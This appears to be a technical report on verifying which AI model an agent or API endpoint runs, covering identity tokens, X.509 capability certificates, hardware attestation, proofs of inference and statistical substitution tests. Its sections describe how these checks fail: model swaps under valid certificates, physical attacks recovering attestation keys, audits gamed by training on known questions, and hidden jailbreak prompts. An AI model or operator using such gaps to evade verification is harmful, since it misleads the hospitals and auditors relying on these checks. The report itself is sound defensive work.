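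The cardiologist first logs in to an identity provider, which could be the hospital's login service, and registers the agent there. Three signed files, called tokens, then support the agent's request. The user's ID token identifies the cardiologist, and the Agent-ID token describes the agent. The delegation token, which the cardiologist signs, authorises that agent to act for her within stated limits. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and should contain an expiry time or an address for checking whether it has been revoked.

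The model version and a hash of the weights would go in the Agent-ID token. South and colleagues allow this token to contain anything from a bare identifier to full system documentation, including the agent's capabilities and limitations. If the delegation token contains a hash of the Agent-ID token, the cardiologist's permission covers only the agent described in the Agent-ID token. When the operator gets a new Agent-ID token for a new model version, the hashes no longer match and the cardiologist has to delegate again. This protection fails if the operator changes the model but keeps the old Agent-ID token.

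Even an honest description can prevent harm. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The patient's file includes a video assessment, but the agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes. The physician overlooks a standard caveat that the agent did not use all the available information. If the agent's credentials had listed its limitations, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

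South and colleagues think a model vendor should do more than put identifying information in the user-agent string, the short text with which software names itself to a website, because services cannot verify it. They suggest that vendors either act as identity providers or issue signed credentials. A vendor that runs its own model is well placed to say which version it is serving. But an identity provider that handles every login can also track an agent across services, so a hospital may have reason to use its own identity provider.

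### The capability-bound certificate

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Genupixel Technology, describes a more detailed credential. It starts from a different problem: an agent can acquire new tools after approval while its credentials stay valid. For example, an agent certified to write and test code might add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Zhou's certificate ties an agent's identity to both its tools and its declared model.

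The certificate extends X.509, the format that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Besides the usual identifiers, public key, dates and issuer's signature, it has fields for:

- the model's provider, name and version
- each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions
- the agent's trust limits, which are its highest access tier, how far it can pass on authority, its maximum request rate and a list of allowed models
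- how closely someone who reruns the agent's work should expect to reproduce its output

The model fields contain names rather than a hash of the weights, so they can identify a version but not the exact weights.

When an agent asks for access, the verifier runs four checks:

1. **Issuing chain.** It confirms that the chain starts with a trusted root and that every signature is valid. No certificate may have wider limits than the one above it.
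2. **Tool hash.** It computes a hash of the agent's current tool list and compares it with the hash in the certificate. Any added, removed or altered tool changes the hash.
3. **Trust limits.** It confirms that the agent's access tier covers the requested resource.
4. **Revocation.** It confirms that the issuer has not withdrawn the certificate.

An agent that creates another agent can certify it only for models on its own list of allowed models. If the hospital certifies a coordinating agent for models A and B, that agent may certify a helper for A alone but not for A and C. The published algorithm compares these lists along the chain, but none of its four checks tests which model is running. If an operator replaces the model, the agent still passes because the certificate, tools, access tier and revocation list have not changed.

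Zhou notes in the preprint that an agent with a valid certificate can run any model and sign its output, and every cryptographic check will still pass. Without behavioural or hardware evidence, the design handles nine of the 12 types of attack Zhou analyses, including changed tools and forged chains, but not model substitution. Zhou proposes adding hardware evidence, a cryptographic proof, or a replay check that reruns the declared model on the recorded input and compares the outputs.

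In one of the preprint's tests, an agent's certificate declared Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system reported a mismatch. This shows that the software can catch a conflict between the certificate and the model the agent is known to be using, which would help when an operator has forgotten to update a settings file. In another test, the declared model matched the certificate, but the agent secretly returned text that an attacker controlled. The certificate checks passed, and only a replay after the run exposed the deception.

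The checks are fast. Zhou reports that verifying the signatures in a chain took 0.097 milliseconds on an Apple M2 computer. All of the added work for one tool call took about 0.62 milliseconds, mostly to write a log entry, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical call. The breakdown doesn't include the revocation check, which could easily take longer than all the other steps together if the verifier has to ask the issuer over the internet.

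Zhou made these measurements on Zhou's own software. The checks raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs of a five-agent system, which puts the true false-alarm rate below 3.3% of runs with 95% confidence. A hospital with hundreds of requests a day would want a much tighter bound before using the checks to control access, since even a 1% rate would mean several false refusals daily.

Frequent tool updates also cause false refusals, because each update invalidates the certificate until somebody issues a new one. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the overhead negligible at under 100 microseconds per operation. That figure excludes the time people need to review the changes. Automatic renewal would save this time, but a harmful update could then get a new certificate without anyone reviewing it.

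An operator may also want to keep its choice of model confidential. Zhou describes a version of the certificate that uses BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove that its declared model is on an approved list without revealing which one. Checking this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as checking the basic version but still fast enough for the cardiologist's request. The proof covers only the model named in the certificate, so it provides no better evidence of which model is running.

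*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a related system that hashes the agent's whole approved definition, including its system prompt, tools, settings and choice of model. The hash is used to detect changes made after approval, such as an engineer selecting a different model in the settings. It would not change if an endpoint answered with another model under the same name. Quadri also assumes that the operator is trustworthy, which is reasonable inside one company but less so when a hospital deals with an outside firm.

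### Standards that can hold a model attribute

An organisation can record a model's identity in several existing credential formats, although their core standards do not define a shared field for it.

| Format | Where the model attribute could go | Who has proposed fields for agents |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | An extension | Zhou |
| OpenID Connect token | A named claim | Nagabhushanaradhya |
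| W3C Verifiable Credential | A property of the agent | Issuers choose their own |
| A2A Agent Card | An extension | Zhou |
| Workload identifier | The certificate or token that contains it | Issuers choose their own |

*Formats that could include a signed statement about a model.*

A W3C Verifiable Credential is a signed set of claims about a person, organisation or piece of software, in a format from the web's main standards body. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example that attaches a benchmark score of 0.785 and a link to the report to an agent's identifier, but does not mention a model. If the operator switched models, the signature would remain valid even though the score described the old model. An issuer that certifies test results should therefore include the model version and configuration it tested.

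A2A is a protocol for communication between agents, and an Agent Card is an A2A agent's public description of itself. The publisher may sign the card, but *AI Identity* points out that no third party confirms where the model came from. A signed card therefore shows who published the claim, and the hospital still has to decide whether to believe that publisher.

Workload identifiers name pieces of running software. Rosomakho and Salowey's *Workload Identifier* (2026), a draft at the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines one as a web-style address that fits inside a certificate or token. SPIFFE, an older scheme of this kind, is already used for agents. *AI Identity* notes that HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, now accepts SPIFFE directly. The identifier names the agent's software, so it can stay the same when the agent's model changes.

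*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards for workloads and OAuth to agents rather than inventing new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted the document, but it is still a draft.

Current practice may be a bigger obstacle than the formats. A separate draft submitted to the IETF (2026) reports that organisations generally do not give each agent its own credential. The person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to set up its credentials, so all the agents in an installation share one. If those agents use different models, no single model version in the shared credential can be correct for all of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers, each in its own format. A bank that deals with several platforms would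 have to learn where each one records the model and what the entry means.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) offers a common set of names for these entries. It is one person's proposal, despite the words "standard extension" in its title. It requires a model name and provider but only recommends a version. One of its sample model names is "gpt-4", which OpenAI has used for more than one release. A hospital that adopted these fields would have to make the version compulsory, and add a hash if its approval covers exact weights.

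The proposal recommends, but does not require, a separate field for attestation, which is evidence from protected hardware about the software and data loaded in a machine. A token can therefore meet every requirement even if the issuer's signature is the only evidence for the model's name.

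## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

Trust in a signed statement depends on its issuer, because whoever holds the signing key decides what to sign. With hardware attestation, the key sits inside protected hardware, which signs a record of the software it has loaded. To pass off another model, a host must break the hardware or exploit something the record leaves out. A cryptographic proof needs no special hardware, since anyone can check the mathematics, but producing one takes far longer than running the model.

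### How attestation works

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the main operating system, and from the host's administrators. Early versions had too little memory for a large model. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, can hold a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models.

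Suppose the company that hosts the hospital's model uses such an environment. Before the hospital releases a record, its policy service asks for an attestation:

1. **Start.** The environment starts from an image, a file that contains its operating system and the inference software.
2. **Measurement.** The hardware hashes the image and the firmware as they load. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
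3. **Challenge.** The policy service sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. **Signature.** The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with a secret key that software cannot extract.
5. **Comparison.** The policy service checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificates, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values the hospital has approved.

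In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) write the signed attestation as σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce), where sk is the hardware's secret key. The nonce is a number used only once, which the hospital sends with its request so that it can tell the hardware signed after the request arrived. Without the nonce, a host could save a valid attestation, load different software and send the saved one.

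As with Zhou's certificates, a harmless update causes false refusals until the hospital approves the new measurement. The hospital also needs a sound way to obtain that measurement. If it copies the value from the host, it can confirm only that the host's software hasn't changed since then. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the image and its build instructions so that anyone can inspect the software, rebuild it and compute the measurement independently.

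### Releasing a key only to approved software

The policy service could check the attestation and then send the record. A stricter gate keeps the record encrypted and gives the key only to an environment with the right measurements. Amazon documents a policy of this kind for its protected environments, called Nitro Enclaves, and its Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys for cloud customers.

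Suppose the hospital encrypts each record with its own data key, and encrypts the data keys with a master key in KMS. The process then has five steps:

1. The hospital reviews the enclave's image and writes its hash into the master key's policy. The policy allows the agent's account to decrypt only if a field called kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384 equals that hash.
2. At 8:40 the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys and obtains an attestation that includes the public one.
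3. The enclave sends KMS the attestation and the encrypted data key for the cardiologist's patient.
4. KMS verifies the attestation and compares the image hash with the policy. If they differ, it refuses, and the record stays encrypted.
5. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key. The server around the enclave passes the reply along but cannot read it.

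The approved hash protects the record only if the rest of the policy is equally strict. A second rule could let an administrator decrypt the record without an attestation, and anyone with permission to edit the policy can replace the hash. Enclaves started in debug mode, which lets engineers watch the software run, report measurements of all zeros, so the hospital should never approve that value.

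Schnabl and colleagues use the same exchange to protect a developer's weights. The enclave attests to its public key, and the developer checks the measurements before encrypting the weights for that enclave. The developer can then run a closed model on someone else's machines without giving their owner a readable copy.

The KMS policy in this example still doesn't identify the model. It checks the image, and the weights may not be in it.

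### Hashing the weights and recording each call

Software often loads a model's weights after the environment has started. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave had no permanent storage and a large image needed several times its own size in memory, so the software had to load the weights after start-up. Two enclaves with identical start-up measurements could therefore run different models.

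A small program in the measured image solves this by hashing the weights when they load. It can reject weights with an unapproved hash or report the hash in a signed statement. The hospital can rely on the report because the hardware has measured the program that makes it. The program should hash the copy in protected memory, since a host could replace a file on an ordinary disk between the check and the loading.

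Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment (TME) works this way. It lets people question a model about private documents, such as patient notes, on a server that none of them trusts. At start-up, it hashes the base weights together with the adapter, then reuses the hash for every call. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, nearly all of them weights). Starting a new environment for each request would add about a minute to the cardiologist's wait, so it makes sense to keep one running.

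For each call, TME signs a second statement:

σ_inf = Sign_sk(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt, and σ_in and σ_M are signed hashes of the input and the model. The hospital knows its own question and the answer it received, so it can hash both and compare the results with the signed hashes. If the operator wants to keep the system prompt secret, it has to publish a commitment, a value that fixes the prompt without revealing it, for the hospital to check against.

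*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It is designed as a sandbox in which regulators can examine an agent before it goes on the market. KNOX hashes the weights once per run and signs a statement for every model call that covers the weights, the input and the output. It uses three models: a planner that lists the expected steps, an executor that carries them out, and a judge that decides whether an action complies with privacy law. The person checking the evidence compares a weight hash for each model. If a hospital approved a similar agent and checked only the executor, the operator could replace the planner without failing the check.

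These signatures add little delay. In KNOX, a hardware attestation takes about four milliseconds. To avoid requesting one for every call, the software creates a signing key inside the environment and has the hardware attest to it once. Each signature then takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Duddu and colleagues report that all of KNOX's checks and records add less than 1% to the running time, not counting the initial hash of the weights or the overhead of using protected hardware.

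TME can also cover several users' results with one hardware attestation by using a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. For four users, the software hashes each result to get A, B, C and D, and the hardware signs

root = Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D))

The third user can compute C from her own result. She needs only D and the combined hash of A and B to recompute the signed root, and she learns nothing useful about the other users' results.

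The start-up hash exists before the hospital releases any data, so a gate can require it. The signed statement for a call exists only after the model has read the record and answered, so it can help audit that access but can't prevent it. It can still be required before the model's answer is acted on. For example, a payment service could hold a transfer until it receives a signed statement that the approved model produced this instruction from this invoice.

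Anything the hashes don't cover can change without affecting the attestation result. KNOX, for example, sets filters for every prompt that limit which files and system functions the agent's tools may use. The hardware attestation covers the state of the environment at start-up, before the software installs the filters. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the attestation alone cannot confirm that the filters are in place, and leave the fix to future work. KNOX also records what each tool returned, but cannot show that the content was true or safe.

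A hospital that approved a serving configuration should therefore list everything it tested, including adapters, system prompt, sampling settings and tools, and find out which hash covers each item. If an operator can change the sampling settings in an unmeasured file, for example, the attestation supports a claim about the exact weights but not the full configuration.

### Tying a test result to a model hash

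A matching hash helps with an access decision only if the hospital knows how that model performed in testing. Attestable Audits, the system designed by Schnabl and colleagues, links the hash to a test result.

The developer sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers. Neither party can read the other's material. The enclave hashes the weights, questions and code, runs the test and produces a single result. It then publishes an attestation that links the result to those hashes.

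When someone wants to use the model, a new enclave downloads that attestation and loads the weights. If the weights' hash differs from the audited one, the enclave stops. Otherwise, each answer comes with a statement covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Nitro Enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on a CPU. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: a summarisation test, a test for toxic replies, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

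| Set-up | Precision | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four processor cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

*Speed, cost and accuracy of the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues.*

The paper puts the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that number matches the second row, where the model ran without an enclave. The enclave's own price gives a ratio of about 48. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token summary would take 163 seconds, compared with about a second and a half on the GPU.

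Most of this gap comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%. The enclave also roughly doubled the price because the team had to rent a larger machine. Protected GPUs avoid much of the problem. TME and KNOX both run on an H100, and Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks that put the overhead of protected hardware below 7%. Memory can still be a constraint. Duddu and He chose small models so that the main model and two supporting ones would fit on a single H100, and they suggest newer chips or several connected GPUs for larger models.

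Attestable Audits also lets a developer quantise a model inside an enclave and publish an attestation that the quantised version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then audit the quantised version and deploy the full one, but the two may behave differently. In the table, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model, partly because the two set-ups allowed different amounts of context.

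Proof that a test result came from a particular model also shows little about how well the model works if the developer prepared for the test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models whose developer knew the audit questions in advance and chose the training data to suit them. One model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on new examples of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked correctly and the audited model was the one in use. They conclude that the test data must be independent of the model and its training data. Attestable Audits can hide the questions from the developer, but the prototype used public benchmarks that any developer could have seen. The hospital would do better to test with its own records that it has never shared.

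### Trust in the hardware

An attestation is reliable only if the hardware maker protects its keys and designs the isolation correctly. In the KMS example, Amazon supplies the hardware, runs the cloud and stores the master key, so the hospital places a great deal of trust in one company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware and letting each user choose which attestation to trust. This strengthens the evidence but raises the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one platform could expose the weights or the test questions.

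Researchers have broken the isolation of several platforms. Some attacks use only software, and the platform's maker can often respond with new firmware. The measurements cover the firmware, so a relying party can then refuse versions with a known flaw. Other attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and mainly threaten the privacy of the record. TME counters one of these by making every answer take the same time to generate.

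Physical attacks are harder to fix. Duddu and colleagues exclude them from KNOX's guarantees and cite three recent examples, all of which require physical access to the machine. WireTap affected Intel SGX, an older technology that protects single programs. Battering RAM affected SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and TEE.fail affected newer servers with Intel TDX and SEV-SNP. TEE.fail also recovered attestation keys, which would let an attacker sign convincing measurements for software that never ran in a protected environment. It showed that this could undermine attestation for Nvidia's protected GPUs too. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

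How much this matters depends on who can reach the server. An agent's operator that rents a machine from a large cloud company would need help from inside the data centre to reach it. A reseller with its own servers already has the access it needs and a reason to lie about the model. The same attestation is therefore much weaker evidence when it comes from the reseller, and the hospital should know where the hardware is and who controls the building. A gate for very sensitive records might accept attestations only from named data centres.

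### Commitments and proofs of inference

With cryptographic proofs, the hospital no longer has to trust the hardware maker. The proofs start with a commitment, a short value computed from the model's weights. Luck and colleagues write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the model and ρ is a random number. The commitment must be hiding, which means that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, which means that nobody can feasibly find a second model that fits the same com.

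When the model answers a request, the host proves that weights matching the commitment turn this input into this output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the hospital learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. An honest host can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has almost no chance of producing one for a false claim, so the hospital can ignore the risk of false acceptance unless the software has bugs.

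The hospital can check the proof without rerunning the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check that C = AB, the proof system extends each matrix to a polynomial that agrees with it at every entry, then picks a random point (u, v) and tests whether

C̃(u, v) = Σ_k Ã(u, k) B̃(k, v)

If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides differ at almost every point, so a test at one random point is very likely to expose the error. With a further protocol, the hospital does not have to compute the sum itself. For steps that are not multiplications, the host shows that each pair of input and output values appears in a public table. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reward models, which score other models' answers.

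Proofs of this kind need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds its numbers, and the rounding can change with the hardware or the number of requests in a batch. The host therefore has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Whole-number versions of two newer models lost less than two percentage points on general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the hospital would have to test and approve that version.

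Proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that *zkLLM*, an earlier system, needed 388.3 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to handle 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, which is still more than 40 times as long as running the whole-number model. Checking the 134.8-mebibyte proof takes another 19 seconds, and Solberg estimates that producing it costs 6.4 cents.

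| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One complete inference | 388.3 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| VRMaaS | Reward models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | One score for up to 1,024 tokens | 49.8 to 206.1 seconds | Liao and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
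| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | By default, one token after up to 1,024 tokens of text | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

*Proving times reported in 2026. The systems used different hardware and proved different things.*

The largest model in the table is Llama 4 Maverick, which the AI developer Anthropic used for its system FlashProve. Each token passes through only 16.15 billion of the model's 400.7 billion parameters. If the reported speed covers the whole batch, 24 full windows of 1,024 tokens take nearly four minutes. By default, each proof checks a single token, the one to which the committed model assigns the highest probability of coming next. A cheaper model would often have produced the same token, so a single proof of this kind is a spot check on the reply. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

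Sable checks the whole reply, including any random choices and the point where the text stops, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models, whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit by protecting each proof separately. That design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 12.8 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

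A host can save time by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) splits Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, fixes the values that pass between them and proves five chunks, three of them chosen at random. The proofs took 1,259 seconds and the check took 46.3 seconds, for a context of at most eight tokens. If a host falsified one of the chunks open to random selection, the sample would include it only about 2% of the time. A completely different model would have the wrong weights in almost every chunk, so a small sample should expose it far more reliably.

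*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method, in which the host commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals those along one path through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the evidence took 12.44 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for almost any access gate, but the method's security depends partly on assumptions outside cryptography.

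A proof of inference also has to be tied to the right request. Liao and colleagues took a valid proof and changed the details attached to it in six ways, such as naming a different request or model. The proof still passed each time because its checks did not cover those details. Their own system verifies the request, the model, the numerical settings and the checking software, and it rejected every such change they tried. They recommend it for delayed audits and settling payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, calls proof systems from industry "early-stage infrastructure".

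The cardiologist could wait 92.5 seconds for a proof, since she asks for the summary twenty minutes before the appointment. The hospital could hold the summary until the proof arrives, which would keep her from relying on the wrong model's work. But the host needs the record to produce the summary and the proof, so the proof comes too late to protect the patient's privacy. To protect both the cardiologist and the patient, the hospital could require an attestation before it releases the record and a proof before anyone uses the summary.

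Attestation and proofs both need the host's cooperation. A customer cannot install protected hardware in another company's data centre or compute a commitment to weights it has never seen. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that hardware attestation depends on providers choosing to adopt it. A hospital with enough business to offer can make attestation a condition of the contract. If the provider of a closed model refuses, the hospital can accept the provider's signed statement of which model it runs, look for clues to the model's identity in its outputs, or withhold the records.

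## Identifying a model by its behaviour

A behavioural test infers a model's identity from its responses or from what an agent does, so it can be used when the provider offers no attestation or proof. Each model assigns its own probabilities to the next token, so its responses form a recognisable pattern over many requests. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or know that anyone is testing. But the result is a statistical estimate that will sometimes be wrong, and the relying party needs trustworthy outputs from the approved model for comparison.

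### What the test is asked to find out

A hospital could try to identify which of several known models is behind an endpoint, as the reseller audit did with its fingerprint test. Researchers call this closed-set identification because it assumes that the reference data includes the true model. Open-set identification also allows the result "unknown", for a model that is not in the reference data. The hospital could instead check only whether the endpoint runs the claimed model, which requires reference data for that model alone.

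An access gate has to establish that the claimed model is running and refuse models that nobody has recorded. No collection of recorded models stays complete for long, because developers keep releasing models and anyone can train an open one further. Which wrong model was running matters little for the access decision, but it may matter more to an auditor. For example, clinicians might have to recheck every summary if a much weaker model wrote them.

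### Why simple comparisons fail

An access check that requires an endpoint to give exactly the same answer as a trusted copy of the model can reject the genuine model. In theory, two copies given the same prompt should write identical text under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable next token. Cai and colleagues tried this in their 2025 comparison of detection methods, using Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Across 100 prompts, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of the local copies. The likely causes are small variations in GPU arithmetic and differences in the providers' software.

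Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style. Earlier researchers could distinguish different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training responses from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.65%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

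Benchmark scores are not very sensitive to quantisation. Llama-3-70B answered 78.17% of MMLU questions correctly, and its 8-bit version 77.84%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Some endpoints return the probability of each token along with the text. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can use these probabilities to detect quantisation or a minor version change. However, they also vary slightly between GPUs and inference programs, and a provider can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues concluded that users had no reliable software method for auditing a determined provider. Later tests have improved on several of these methods but haven't overturned that conclusion.

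### Comparing two sets of outputs

Even a genuine copy of a model varies from one response to the next, so a better test compares many responses at once. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags the genuine model, which would make a gate wrongly refuse it access. Its power is the chance that it flags an endpoint that is substituting another model. If the power is 0.7, the gate will accept such an endpoint three times in ten.

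Gao and colleagues, whose survey of Llama endpoints came up earlier, developed a two-sample test for this purpose. The auditor collects several responses to the same prompts from the endpoint (E) and from a trusted copy (T), with the same settings. For any two responses, the software counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then averages these counts within each set and between the sets, and computes

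MMD² = S(E, E) + S(T, T) − 2 S(E, T)

where S is the average count and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose, with invented figures, that two responses from the same source share 30 of 50 tokens on average, but an endpoint response and a trusted response share only 22. The result is 30 + 30 − 44, or 16. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero.

To judge whether 16 is large, the software pools all the responses, splits them at random into two sets and redoes the calculation, repeating this process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

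Cai and colleagues used this test to look for 8-bit versions of Llama models. For the smaller model, the test's power stayed below 0.2 even when every response came from the 8-bit version. It worked better for the larger model, but when only 20% of responses came from the 8-bit version, its power fell to about 0.05, which is also how often it flags an honest endpoint.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

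The two-sample test sends each prompt several times, which a provider might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and uses ordinary user questions. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The auditor gets one response from the endpoint and 100 from the trusted copy.
2. **Score.** For each token in a response, the trusted copy ranks every possible token by probability, and the software notes the actual token's place. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so a response full of unlikely words gets a high score.
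3. **Rank.** The software finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 trusted scores. The rank is r = (L + U·t)/100, where L is the number of lower scores, t is the number of ties, and U is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. **Repeat.** The auditor does the same with 99 more prompts.
5. **Test.** If the endpoint runs the same model, the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many ranks near one end, or in the middle, suggest a different model.

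For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced positions:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rank. The auditor flags the endpoint if a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time with the genuine model.

One test takes 100 requests to the endpoint and 10,000 responses from the trusted copy, each of at most 30 tokens. The auditor must be able to run the model locally, so the method works only for open models.

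Zhu and colleagues varied the share of responses that came from a substitute, from none to all, and measured the test's power at each level. The table gives the area under the curve of power against that share, which is roughly the average power. A value near 1 would mean the test caught almost any amount of substitution.

| What the endpoint ran instead | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
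| Gemma-2-9B in 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B in 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B in 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B in 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

*Average power in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A jailbreak prompt tells the model to ignore its safety rules.*

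The rank-based test is good at detecting a hidden jailbreak prompt but nearly useless for detecting 8-bit quantisation. A hospital that approved exact weights at 16-bit precision could not rely on the test to reveal that it was being served an 8-bit version instead.

Such tests can easily raise false alarms on live services. One service left out the space at the start of each Mistral response, and the two-sample test flagged it every time, while the rank-based test flagged it only 18.8% of the time. After the team restored the space, the two-sample test's rate fell to 21.1%. The rank-based test also flagged the genuine Llama model in 9.4% of trials when only the type of GPU differed, although its intended false-alarm rate was 5%.

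The rank-based test flagged two other companies' Llama endpoints in more than 96% of trials. Those endpoints clearly differed from the local copy, but the test can't show whether the cause was the weights, the precision or some other setting.

### Allowing for honest differences

Providers rarely serve a model exactly as an auditor would. They may choose another temperature (the setting that makes token choice more or less random), add a system prompt, or apply a penalty that discourages repetition. An auditor can tolerate these differences by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the test will then miss more substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by observing that an honest provider's settings make all the responses slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, whereas occasional substitution produces a few very unlikely responses.

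Their test first runs each response through a trusted copy and measures how surprising it is:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

The surprise of a token, sₜ, is the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ is the expected surprise under the model at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. A typical response has a z near zero.

The software then tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that a legitimate setting causes. It then counts the responses whose z is still above 3. To set the limit for this count, the team ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that it stayed within in 95% of simulated audits, and they used the largest of these as the limit. In their experiments, the limit was between five and eight responses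 out of 200.

One study tested 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. It classed them as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. To measure how often the test detected a substitution, the study built batches in which a substitute model wrote about 10% of the responses. Some batches used short answers and fixed settings, and others used longer answers and default settings.

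| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
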